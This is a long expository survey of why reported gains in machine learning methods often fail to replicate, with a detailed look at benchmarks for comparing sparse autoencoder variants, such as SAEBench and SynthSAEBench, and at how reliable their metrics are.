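The Transformer is the network design behind nearly all current language models. Researchers have proposed many changes to it, but few have come into general use. To find out why, Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested more than 40 of these changes in one code base, on a model with about 220 million parameters. Most of the reported gains disappeared or were no larger than the variation between random seeds. Narang and colleagues suggested that many changes help only in the setting where their inventors tested them, or depend on details of the original code.

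More recently, *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) reported similar results for 20 newer changes tested on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. With 20 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, about one would look like an improvement by chance, so the researchers used a stricter threshold. Only two changes passed. At 3 billion parameters, training with one of those two broke down in all three runs, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500. A gain can therefore hold across repeated runs at one model size and fail at another.

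Optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's weights during training, are a partial exception. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, cited a list of well over a hundred, of which most people use very few. They thought that after-the-fact studies would rarely settle disputes over which optimizer is best, because supporters of a losing method can always object to how others tuned it. So they set up a competition in which entrants state in advance how they will tune their optimizer, and the score depends on how quickly it reaches a fixed error on unseen data across eight tasks.

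Dahl and colleagues tried eight popular optimizers as a starting point and found substantial differences. NadamW did well on all eight tasks. Optimizers like it outperformed simpler ones partly because they are easier to tune, since it is hard to specify a good range of settings for the simpler ones. Dahl and colleagues therefore argued that researchers can only compare optimizers together with the procedures used to tune them.

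### Disentangled representations

A picture of a toy car depends on a few things that can vary separately, such as the shape of the car and the angle of the camera. Disentanglement researchers assumed that real-world data generally has such underlying factors. They wanted a network to represent each factor with its own number, without using labels for the factors. Most of them modified the variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses each input into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the input from it. They usually added a term to the loss, as many SAE variants do. Their term encouraged the numbers to be statistically independent.

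Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method of this kind can work on all data. Their theorem applies to two or more independent factors *z*, whose joint density is the product of the separate densities. For any such factors, there are infinitely many one-to-one functions *f* for which

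$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j} \neq 0 \;\text{ for all } i, j \text{ almost everywhere}, \qquad P(z \le u) = P(f(z) \le u) \;\text{ for all } u$$

The first condition means that *f* makes each new factor depend on every old one. The second means that the new factors have the same distribution as the old ones.

For example, suppose that images vary only in size, $z_1$, and brightness, $z_2$, and that these are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. Define two mixtures:

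$$a = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

These are also independent and standard normal. Drawing *a* and *b* at random and calculating size and brightness from them produces the same images, with the same frequencies, as drawing size and brightness directly. An algorithm that has only the images therefore cannot tell which pair is the true one. If it always returns size and brightness, it will be wrong whenever the true factors are *a* and *b*. The argument also works for other continuous distributions, because one can convert each factor to a normal distribution, mix them as above, and convert the results back.

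The theorem doesn't rule out a method working on particular kinds of data. Locatello and colleagues noted that real data may have additional structure, which a method can use if it has the right built-in assumptions, or inductive biases. Sparsity is such an assumption for SAEs. In the earlier example with three features in a plane, two dictionaries reconstructed every point perfectly, and only the sparsity penalty favored the true one.

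The theorem shows how much the recovery claim depends on sparsity being the right assumption, but it does not refute the claim. When "royal" and "male" always occurred together, the same penalty favored a single merged latent over the two true ones.

Locatello and colleagues then tested how well the methods work in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models, covering six kinds of VAE, six strengths of the extra loss term and seven data sets, with 50 random seeds per setting. The images were artificial or carefully controlled, so the true factors were known and the team could score each model with six published measures of disentanglement.

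The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A run with poor settings and a lucky seed often beat one with good settings and an unlucky seed, so someone who trained each method once could easily have picked the wrong winner.

On new data, a researcher would not know the true factors and would have to choose a model without them. The team found no clear relationship between disentanglement and scores that need no labels, such as reconstruction error. When they took the best settings from one data set and used them on another, the resulting model did at least as well as a randomly chosen one 59% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. On the same data set with a new random seed, the figure was 81%.

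The extra loss terms mostly did what they were written to do, but this did not reliably bring their designers closer to what they wanted. A VAE adds random noise to its numbers during training, and with the noise included, the numbers became less correlated as the loss term became stronger. Researchers normally use the numbers without the noise, though, and for most methods those became more correlated.

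There was little evidence of practical benefit either. Supporters of disentanglement expected it to help a classifier learn from fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues found that higher disentanglement scores did not reliably go with a smaller gap in accuracy between classifiers trained on 100 labelled examples and those trained on 10,000. They advised caution about this result because none of the methods had reliably produced disentangled models, and because the study had not tested other possible benefits such as interpretability. Measuring disentanglement was also difficult. Five of the six measures tended to agree, but how strongly depended on the data set, and *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, reports systematic differences between the measures.

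The team recommended giving the methods more information, such as which images share a factor or the order of frames in a video. Temporal SAEs use the order of tokens in a similar way. Locatello's thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), lists later work on learning causes from data, on fairness, and on whether disentangled representations transfer to realistic settings. At least in his case, the negative results led to different questions rather than another loss term.

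### Why gains disappeared and which ones survived

Most of the lost gains had ordinary causes, and the recommender papers contain examples of nearly all of them. In one paper, the inventors took the settings for two competing methods from earlier papers and did not tune them for the new data. According to their code, they also picked the best training length on the test set, separately for each accuracy measure. In another paper, the new method beat every simple method by a wide margin on one data set, but Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues noticed that the published test set contained far more popular items than a random selection would. With a randomly selected test set, the method did slightly worse than recommending the most popular items to everyone.

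Weak comparisons also spread from paper to paper. Neural Collaborative Filtering, published in 2017, became a standard baseline for later research. It lost to simple methods on one data set and to a linear method from 2011 on another, so a new method that beat it was not necessarily better than older ones.

Choosing settings on test data can make one method look better than another when it isn't. In the domain-generalization study, invariant risk minimization scored 70.2% on Colored MNIST, a data set that the method's inventors had designed, and ordinary training scored 58.5% when settings were chosen on data from the test domain. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings without such data, both methods scored about 52%. Someone who applies a classifier to an unfamiliar domain has no test data to tune on, so the advantage would not exist in practice.

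The gains that survived tended to depend on the data or the measure. One neural recommender, Mult-VAE, was 10% to 20% better than the simple methods in every test. Compared with the linear method from 2011, it found up to 5% more of the relevant items but was no better at ranking them. A tie in such a study also doesn't prove that a new method is worthless. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found it hard to improve substantially on ordinary training with these data sets, but they explicitly did not claim that the specialized methods could never beat it.

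### An agreed target

Most of these disputes had a fairly clear answer because researchers already agreed on what their methods were for. A metric-learning system should find images of the same class, which can be checked against the labels. A recommender should predict what people chose. Researchers still argued about how to score the methods, and some popular scores were poor. A generator that had stored its training images, for instance, would get a perfect FID score. They could recognize such faults because they knew what a good result was, and Musgrave and colleagues could replace Recall@1 with a better measure of the same thing. Even in disentanglement, which had no agreed definition, researchers could test methods on images whose factors they knew.

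Nobody has a list of the true features in a real language model. If researchers tune the SAE variants equally and repeat the runs, they can learn which one reconstructs activations best or has the least absorption, but not whether its latents are closer than the others' to the features the network uses.

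## What did shared benchmarks find, and can they rank the variants?

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, compared seven SAE designs, all trained on the same data, on eight measures. ReLU SAEs did worst on five measures, and Matryoshka SAEs did best on five. Chanin (2026) tested the benchmark in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* He concluded that researchers should stop using two of its measures, both of which had favored Matryoshka SAEs, and that the others distinguish poorly between similar designs.

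### Evaluations before SAEBench

Human ratings had shown no clear difference between the new encoders of 2024. In August of that year, Anthropic's interpretability team reported that most variants performed about equally well, and better than the ReLU design.

In the paper that introduced p-annealing, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on models that play chess and Othello, because the state of the board supplies known features to check the SAEs against. Ordinary text has no equivalent, so the method does not carry over to language models.

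*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) evaluated SAEs on a single narrow language task. GPT-2 small can complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and earlier research had worked out which parts of the model do this. Makelov and colleagues used that knowledge to build a dictionary from labels and compared SAEs with it. Building such a dictionary requires a detailed understanding of the task, so the approach is hard to extend to thousands of concepts.

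### How SAEBench works

Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs on activations from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and of the much smaller Pythia-160M. The SAEs covered seven variants (ReLU, gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, p-annealing and Matryoshka), three sizes (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target values of L0 from 20 to 640. They trained every SAE on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, with the same learning rate.

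These choices make 252 combinations, so each had about one training run. The comparison controlled for data and sparsity, but the team did not tune each design separately or repeat the runs, both of which a full reality-check study would do. Some team members had a stake in the result, though their stakes were spread over several rival designs. Karvonen had helped develop p-annealing and Matryoshka SAEs, and Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda had worked on gated and JumpReLU SAEs.

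The first of the eight measures is loss recovered, the usual check on reconstruction. For *automated interpretability*, GPT-4o-mini described 1,000 latents from each SAE, then, in a separate prompt, used each description to guess which of 14 passages activate the latent. Ten of the passages are random. If none of those ten activates the latent, always answering "none" is right for 71% of the passages, so a score of 0.8 is only about 9 percentage points above that baseline.

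*Sparse probing* measures whether single latents match labeled concepts. The team used 35 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text is in a certain language or whether a biography describes a nurse. For each question, they found the latent whose average activation differed most between the two answers and trained a classifier on that latent alone. They also tried two and five latents. The *absorption* measure, which uses the first-letter task from *A is for Absorption*, records how much of a first-letter direction comes from latents other than the main ones for that letter. Unlike the original version, it counts partial absorption and works in every layer.

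The other measures involve editing latent activations. In *RAVEL*, which Huang, Wu and colleagues developed in 2024, researchers replace some of the latent activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". They then check whether the language model places Paris in Japan while still completing "People in Paris speak" with "French". The score averages how well the edit makes the intended change ("cause") and how well it leaves other facts alone ("isolation"). For *unlearning*, researchers look for latents that activate on texts about dangerous biology but rarely on Wikipedia, and force them to negative values whenever they activate. The score depends on how far accuracy on biology questions falls while accuracy on unrelated subjects stays above 99%.

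*Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. Its training data contains only male professors and female nurses, so it learns to rely on gender as well as profession. Researchers set the latents most closely related to gender to zero and test the classifier on balanced data:

$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{edited}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

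Here *A* is accuracy at identifying professions, and the ideal classifier is trained directly on profession. Suppose the biased classifier scores 60%, the edit raises this to 75%, and the ideal classifier scores 95%. Then SCR is 15/35, or 0.43.

*Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) extends the idea to several classes. For example, researchers zero the latents most closely related to dentists, measure how much accuracy the "dentist" classifier loses, and subtract the average accuracy lost by the classifiers for other professions. If the dentist classifier loses 12 percentage points and the others lose 2 on average, TPP is 0.10. The main results for both SCR and TPP use 20 latents, few enough for a person to inspect by hand.

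### What SAEBench found

At L0 below 100, BatchTopK SAEs reconstructed best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU SAEs. At L0 between 100 and 500, the differences mostly disappeared, except that p-annealing and ReLU SAEs still did worse.

ReLU SAEs also had the worst scores for absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP, but were about as good as the others at unlearning. Wide ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200, which is outside the range most researchers use, had the best scores of any SAEs on one-latent probing.

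Matryoshka SAEs scored best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP, mainly at L0 values from 40 to 200. Above 200, other variants often did better. Reconstruction quality predicted these scores poorly. For instance, P-annealing SAEs beat gated SAEs on absorption, although gated SAEs recovered more of the loss.

As dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents, reconstruction and automated interpretability improved for every design. Absorption got worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. SCR scores, measured by removing 20 latents, fell for most designs but rose for Matryoshka and, from a very low level, for ReLU. Most designs still did worse at the larger width when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of latents removed from 5 to 500, which suggests that scores fell not only because 20 latents are a smaller part of a wider dictionary.

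Karvonen and colleagues suspected that feature splitting lowered the widest dictionaries' scores, because it spreads a concept over more latents than the researcher removes. Another possible explanation is too little training, since every SAE got the same number of tokens. This is less likely because the Gemma Scope SAEs, which Google DeepMind trained on billions of tokens, also got worse absorption, SCR and TPP scores as width increased to a million latents.

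Matryoshka's advantage on SCR did not appear in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attributed this to the model, which may represent professions and demographic groups too weakly for the test to work. Their explanation is plausible, but with only two models, it is hard to tell whether the test failed or Matryoshka's advantage depends on the model, as the rankings of GANs depended on the data set.

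No single L0 was best on every measure. Sparser codes were often easier to interpret, while RAVEL and TPP scores were highest above an L0 of 400. The team suggested an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise and advised against combining the measures into one score, because any weighting would be arbitrary. They also warned that their labeled concepts involve only a small fraction of each SAE's latents.

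### How large must a difference be?

Chanin, who had helped build SAEBench, audited six of its measures. He left out absorption, because it tests for one particular fault, and unlearning, because it needs models trained for chat. One of the six, *sae-probes*, is a newer version of sparse probing that the maintainers added after publication. It uses 113 data sets instead of five and tunes each classifier by cross-validation.

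He first took one 65,000-latent JumpReLU SAE from Gemma Scope and ran each evaluation five times with different random seeds. The SAE stayed the same, so any change in the score was noise from the evaluation. From the standard deviation *s* of the five scores, he calculated how far apart two SAEs must be, with one evaluation each, before a researcher can be reasonably confident that they differ. The difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation √2 times as large as one score. Because *s* itself comes from only five runs, the multiplier for 95% confidence is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96:

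$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

For one-latent sparse probing *s* is 0.009, so the minimum reliable difference is about 0.035, or three and a half percentage points of accuracy.

| Measure | Average score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
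| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.263 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 20 latents | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.063 |

The last two differences come from applying the same formula to Chanin's standard deviations. For TPP, the minimum reliable difference is larger than the score, so a single evaluation gives almost no evidence about which of two such SAEs is better.

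RAVEL's combined score is very stable across runs, but its two components, cause and isolation, are not, with standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. Their errors must nearly cancel in the average, so a run that changes the intended fact more successfully also disturbs other facts more.

These thresholds are rules of thumb. On the 16,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE, the noise in one-latent probing was only about half as large. If five evaluations are averaged per SAE, the formula for one-latent probing gives about 0.013 instead of 0.035. But averaging repeated evaluations reduces only measurement noise, not differences between training runs.

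### Are the reported gaps larger than the noise?

Sparse probing probably can't rank the variants in most cases. Karvonen and colleagues reported that scores fell in a narrow range and did little to distinguish designs, widths or levels of sparsity. Among the Gemma Scope SAEs, for example, the 16,000-latent SAE averaged 0.756 over five evaluations and the 65,000-latent one averaged 0.722. The difference of 0.034 is probably real for that set of questions, but someone who evaluated each SAE once could not have relied on it. With sae-probes, both SAEs scored 0.763, so the wider SAE's apparent disadvantage may come from the choice of five data sets.

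The gaps in SCR are larger. Karvonen and colleagues described margins of 30–40% in favor of Matryoshka SAEs on SCR and absorption. Even if these margins are relative, 30% of a typical SCR score of 0.26 is about 0.08, well above the minimum of 0.031. Evaluation noise therefore can't explain Matryoshka's lead on SCR, but it is unclear whether a higher SCR score means a better SAE.

Large departures from the usual design can also produce clear gaps. In *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) replaced the encoder with a search that repeatedly adjusts all the latents for each input. The team included Chanin and Bruno Olshausen, a pioneer of sparse coding. They used sae-probes and RAVEL from SAEBench. At a width of 524,288 latents, their SAE scored 0.789 on one-latent sae-probes, and a Matryoshka SAE scored 0.774. The gap of 0.015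 is almost four times the minimum for sae-probes and more than seven times the standard deviation between training runs, which was 0.002 for both designs. On the older version of sparse probing, a gap of this size in a single evaluation would have been indistinguishable from noise.

Their RAVEL score was 0.827, compared with 0.748 for BatchTopK, an even clearer difference. But the designs scored closer to each other on sae-probes with five latents than with one. The ranking also varied with width when Vafaii and colleagues scored the same classifiers by two other common measures.

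Differences among the established designs were much smaller. As the dictionary grew from 16,384 to 524,288 latents, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs each gained only about 0.006 on one-latent probing. A Gemma Scope JumpReLU SAE of the largest width scored 0.7735, almost the same as the Matryoshka SAE, even though it was trained on 160 times as much data. Perhaps the two SAEs isolate labeled concepts equally well, or perhaps much of what improves with training has little effect on this score.

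### Do higher scores mean better autoencoders?

To test whether the metrics measure SAE quality, and not only whether they give consistent results, Chanin scored copies of SAEs saved throughout training, on the assumption that training should make an SAE better. He trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens, each with a *k* of 50 or 100. Scores for sae-probes, sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's combined measure rose during training. But TPP and SCR scores fell for all four SAEs when measured with 50 or more latents set to zero. For both BatchTopK SAEs, SCR fell even with only ten latents set to zero. For the one with a *k* of 50, it dropped by about 0.09 between 100 million tokens and the end of training.

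This is suspicious but not decisive. An SAE could get better at reconstruction during training while its specific latents absorb more of what its general latents should represent. A falling SCR score would then correctly show that the SAE isolates concepts less well. The difference between designs partly fits this explanation, because SCR with ten latents rose very slightly for the Matryoshka SAE with *k* at 50. But absorption does not explain the decline with 500 latents, which should be enough to include a concept even after it has split.

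Artificial data with known features allows a more direct check. Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs on SynthSAEBench, a collection of artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. He measured how well each SAE's directions matched the true ones, and whether the SAEs that matched better also got higher benchmark scores. A rank correlation of +1 between the two would mean that the benchmark put the SAEs in the right order, and zero would mean no relation.

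| Measure | Few latents | Many latents |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | +0.70 (1 latent) | +0.49 (16 latents) |
| SCR | +0.65 (10 latents) | −0.64 (500 latents) |
| TPP | −0.03 (10 latents) | +0.60 (500 latents) |

These figures are for features common enough that the SAEs had room to learn them. The sparse probing figures come from tests of one feature at a time. With 16 latents, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 on those tests, which made it hard to tell a good SAE from a mediocre one. On tests that combined several features, the correlation with 16 latents was +0.87.

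SCR with ten latents did almost as well as one-latent probing, so the case against it depends partly on other results. It gave 11 of the 35 trained SAEs a higher score than a perfect SAE, whose directions and activations Chanin had copied from the true features. When he changed how often the artificial features occurred or how much their strengths varied, the correlation between score and SAE quality ranged from +0.90 to −0.10, though each version included only five trained SAEs. With 50 or more latents, better SAEs tended to get lower scores, but the correlation was still positive with 20, the number Karvonen and colleagues used. Their SCR results are therefore weak evidence, and not enough to justify choosing one design over another.

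The case against TPP is stronger. With ten latents, TPP scores were unrelated to how well an SAE had learned the common features. They correlated more strongly with SAE quality (+0.42) when the test used rare features that the SAEs had no room for, although Chanin wanted a good measure to show no correlation there.

The most reliable measure, sae-probes, has a serious gap because it does not test the decoder. Chanin took a 16,000-latent Gemma Scope SAE and shuffled its decoder, so that each latent added some other latent's direction to the reconstruction. This made the SAE useless for reconstruction or editing. Its sae-probes score stayed at 0.881, automated interpretability stayed at 0.790, and sparse probing moved only from 0.858 to 0.857, because all three use only the encoder's output. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and SCR and TPP fell to about zero. Since the recovery claim is about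 the directions in the dictionary, a good sae-probes score can support it only indirectly. RAVEL is the only measure in the audit that depends on the decoder and also gave stable, sensible results.

### Can the benchmark separate similar designs?

Most new variants differ from an older one in a single detail, such as a penalty or an activation function. Chanin imitated this by comparing four versions of the Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested dictionaries they used at each training step, from one to four. He trained each version three times with different seeds and scored it on 34 metrics at regular intervals during training. For each metric, he divided the variation into differences between versions, differences between seeds, and fluctuations during a training run.

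Differences between versions accounted for more than 20% of the variation in only seven of the 34 scores. If a score were pure noise, this would happen less than once in a thousand times. Three of the seven scores measure how accurately the SAE reconstructs activations, and one is the share of latents that are alive. The other three are sae-probes with one and with five latents, and RAVEL's combined score. For one-latent sparse probing, the version explained 5% of the variation and the training seed 71%.

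On nine of the 34 scores, each of the three seeds produced a different best version. These included SCR and TPP with ten latents and one-latent sparse probing. A researcher who trained each version once would have reported a winner that depended on the seed. If the winner were random each time, three seeds would give three different winners in 38% of cases, or about 13 of the 34 scores. As Chanin points out, the count of nine is therefore not extra evidence against the benchmark.

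The scores also stopped agreeing when the SAEs were similar. The average rank correlation between scores was +0.44 for the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs that he trained for longer, but +0.08 for the four Matryoshka versions. With so many scores and so little agreement, a researcher could find a score that favors almost any new design.

Chanin's results on real activations come mostly from one layer of Gemma 2 2B and use three seeds, the minimum for this kind of analysis. The training runs were also short, at 300 million tokens each, and may have ended before some differences appeared. But many papers on variants use similar models and run lengths, so the noise he found probably affects them too.

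### Other benchmarks

SAEBench's interpretability score depends on a language model's judgments, which can vary between runs. Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, proposed a score that needs no judge. They had GPT-4.1 write five pairs of contrasting stories for each of 1,000 subjects. For each pair, they recorded the largest difference in any latent's average activation between the two stories, and the largest departure of any latent from its average over the whole collection. Their score adds the two values and subtracts a penalty for many active latents.

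Gulko and colleagues compared six designs on Gemma 2 2B, leaving out Matryoshka SAEs, and found that TopK and p-annealing SAEs scored highest. They reported a rank correlation of 0.71 with SAEBench's interpretability scores, but they had chosen the weight of the sparsity penalty to maximize this agreement. Without the penalty, the correlation was 0.55. Part of the agreement therefore comes from sparsity, which a researcher can measure without any stories, so the result does not independently confirm SAEBench. The high rank of p-annealing is further evidence that reconstruction is a poor predictor of other scores, since p-annealing was next to last on reconstruction in SAEBench at low L0.

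In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used human labels instead. They trained JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on two image models, CLIP and DINOv2. For each label, such as "spotted breast" in a collection of bird photographs, they searched for up to three latents whose combined activity matched it. They then used an image generator to change one attribute of the photographs at a time. If a bird's breast changes from plain to spotted, the latents for "spotted" should switch on and those for "plain" should switch off.

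This second test sometimes contradicted the first. On CLIP's representations of birds, larger TopK dictionaries matched the labels better, up to 2,048 latents, but responded much less well to edits. A latent can match a label by responding to something that often appears with the labeled property in photographs, rather than to the property itself. Sparse probing scores have the same weakness. When the generator removed an object from everyday scenes, Matryoshka SAEs generally responded less well than the other designs, although they kept improving up to a larger dictionary size. Klotz and colleagues recommended dictionaries of moderate size but did not name a best design. All four designs matched the labels much less well than classifiers trained on those labels.

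### Which rankings hold up?

At a given L0, the 2024 encoders reconstruct activations better than the ReLU design. This is the oldest result and still the best supported. Several teams have found the same ordering, and reconstruction error separates SAEs more clearly than any other measure in Chanin's audit.

Matryoshka's lead on five measures shrinks considerably once the less reliable ones are discounted. Three of the five are SCR, TPP and sparse probing, and the sparse probing scores were noisy and close together. RAVEL is more reliable, but its ranking may not hold in other conditions. In the comparison by Vafaii and colleagues, BatchTopK had the highest RAVEL score of the conventional SAEs they trained at 524,288 latents, ahead of Matryoshka. Those SAEs were trained on only 50 million tokens, a tenth as many as in SAEBench, so this does not overturn the earlier result.

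Chanin did not audit the remaining measure, absorption, so its noise is unknown, but noise of the size he found elsewhere could not produce the nearly tenfold difference in the original Matryoshka study. Matryoshka training was designed to reduce absorption, and it almost certainly does so on the first-letter task. The evidence that it also makes a better dictionary in general is much weaker than the count of five out of eight suggests.

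Nobody can yet rank TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and gated SAEs on anything except reconstruction. They may be equally good, or one may be better by an amount that these measures can't detect. Chanin argues that progress on SAE designs depends on adding up small improvements. If researchers can't tell small improvements from luck, they will sometimes build on a change that did nothing and discard one that helped.

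## Do the variants recover features that are known in advance?

Nobody has a list of the features in a real network, so researchers sometimes test SAEs on activations they make themselves. They choose the feature directions, decide which features are present in each example and how strongly, add them up, and train an SAE on the sums. The representation claim is then true by construction, which makes the task a puzzle in Kuhn's sense, one known to have a solution. If the SAE learns the wrong directions, that is evidence against the recovery claim only. A design that fails on such data is unlikely to do better on a real network, but one that succeeds may still fail on a network whose activations have a different structure.

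Two teams ran large experiments of this kind in 2026. Every variant missed many features except under the simplest conditions, and the teams' rankings of the variants conflicted.

### When is there only one sparse code?

Even with the right dictionary, an activation may have more than one sparse code. If the dictionary contains three unit vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane, the sum of the first two equals the third multiplied by −1, so the same activation could represent two features or one. An SAE's feature activations can't be negative, which rules out this ambiguity but not all others.

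Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, cite a theorem on this question that David Donoho and Michael Elad published in 2003. Let μ be the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between any two directions in the dictionary. A code with *K* active features is the sparsest one possible, and the only one that sparse, if

$$K < \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

In the plane, μ is ½ and the limit is 1.5, so the theorem covers one active feature but not two. This is a worst-case guarantee, and codes with many more active features than the limit are often unique too. Compressed sensing theory gives a less strict condition for directions that are well spread out. If *K* of *N* features are active in *M* dimensions, recovery is possible when *M* is at least about *K* log(*N*/*K*), up to a constant factor. For 1,000 features with 10 active, that is about 46 dimensions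 times the constant.

Both rules assume that the dictionary is known, whereas an SAE has to learn it. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that learning the dictionary is computationally hard in general and has no unique solution unless the data meets fairly strong conditions. Some of the positive results show that the true dictionary is a local minimum of an L1 objective when features are sparse enough, so training that starts close to it can stay there. They don't show that training from a random start will find it.

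### The limits of a one-step encoder

Sparse coding searches for the best code for each input separately, while an SAE computes every latent in one step from a weighted sum. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, call the resulting loss of accuracy the amortisation gap. They prove that an SAE always has this gap if there are more features than dimensions and any two features can occur together.

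To see why, suppose feature 1 occurs alone with strength 2, so latent 1 must equal 2. If feature 2 is added, latent 1 must still equal 2, so feature 2 must contribute zero to it. The same is true of every pair, so each latent's encoder direction must be at right angles to every feature except its own, which is impossible when features outnumber dimensions. In the plane, for example, no direction is at right angles to two of the three features. Thresholds don't remove the problem, because JumpReLU and TopK also leave the values of active latents unchanged.

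The theorem is about recovering every possible code exactly. Earlier proofs show that a one-step encoder can identify the active features with high probability on typical inputs, if it starts near the right dictionary. An SAE could also learn the right directions but estimate their strengths slightly wrong. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) likewise treats an SAE as an approximation to sparse coding, with a gap that depends on how expressive and well trained the encoder is.

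To test how much the gap matters, O'Neill and colleagues made data from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, sparse coding matched the true directions about 10% better than a ReLU SAE. The team also trained an encoder with an extra hidden layer on GPT-2 small. Its latents had a median automated interpretability score of 0.83, compared with about 0.6 for both the SAE and sparse coding. These results suggest that a stronger encoder can help, but the artificial features were independent and they did not test the 2024 designs.

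### An SAE can be too sparse

Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice and accept some loss of accuracy at lower values. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso showed that an SAE also learns the wrong dictionary when L0 is too low. They built activations from five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each feature was present 40% of the time, so two were active on average, and one of the five tended to occur with each of the others. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly.

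They then gave an SAE the correct dictionary and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Training moved the SAE away from that dictionary, and the latents for the other four features each gained a component of the common feature. This component was negative when the common feature tended not to occur with the others. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might similarly gain a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

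Mixing features can lower the SAE's error. Suppose two perpendicular features of strength 1 each occur alone on 10% of inputs and together on another 10%, and the SAE can use one latent per input. With the correct directions, it misses one feature whenever both are present, so its average squared error is 0.100. Tilting the first latent 32 degrees toward the second feature lowers the error to 0.038. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that in such a case the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the error. This is feature hedging again, but caused by too few active latents rather than too small a dictionary.

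In a larger test, with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 at the same L0. The correct SAE would therefore have looked worse on the usual curve of reconstruction against sparsity. Every latent was affected at an L0 of 5, but an SAE with an L0 of 18 still learned many features correctly. When the L0 rose from 2 to 11 during training, many latents stayed wrong, whereas the SAE learned the correct features when the L0 fell from 20 to 11.

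Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for signs of mixing in the dictionary. If many latents contain pieces of the same features, their directions should be more alike. They averaged the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of latents, and on artificial data this average was lowest at the true L0. For SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, which was also roughly where sparse probing worked best. They concluded that most SAEs in use are too sparse, since many public ones have an L0 below 100. The evidence for the figure of 200 is weaker than the evidence that too low an L0 causes mixing. In one Gemma layer the average was nearly flat over a wide range, and they recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low.

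This weakens the case for the 2024 encoders, whose lead in reconstruction was clearest at low L0. If the correct L0 is near 200, part of that lead could come from mixing features more effectively. In JumpReLU's favor, the same researchers found that it reached nearly the correct L0 on artificial data across a wide range of sparsity penalties.

### SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, made artificial data that is closer to what they expect in a language model. Chanin later used this data to audit SAEBench's metrics. The data has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and 34 are active on average. The most common feature has a base frequency of 40% and the rarest 0.05%. About two thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a feature can occur only if its more general parent does, and two children of the same parent never occur together. Some features are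 also correlated in other ways.

The recommended SAEs have only 4,096 latents, on the assumption that real models have more features than any SAE has latents. Each design was trained five times at each L0 from 15 to 45. The first score measures how closely the latents' directions match those of the true features. Each latent is paired with a different true feature to maximize the total cosine similarity, and the score is the average over the pairs. The second is the F1 score of each latent as a detector of the feature closest to it.

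Matryoshka SAEs did best on both scores, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs came next and were nearly equal, as they are on language models. The order stayed largely the same when the researchers changed the strength of the correlations, the frequency of the features or the depth of the trees. But when feature strengths varied widely, the old L1 design matched the true directions best, which the researchers could not explain.

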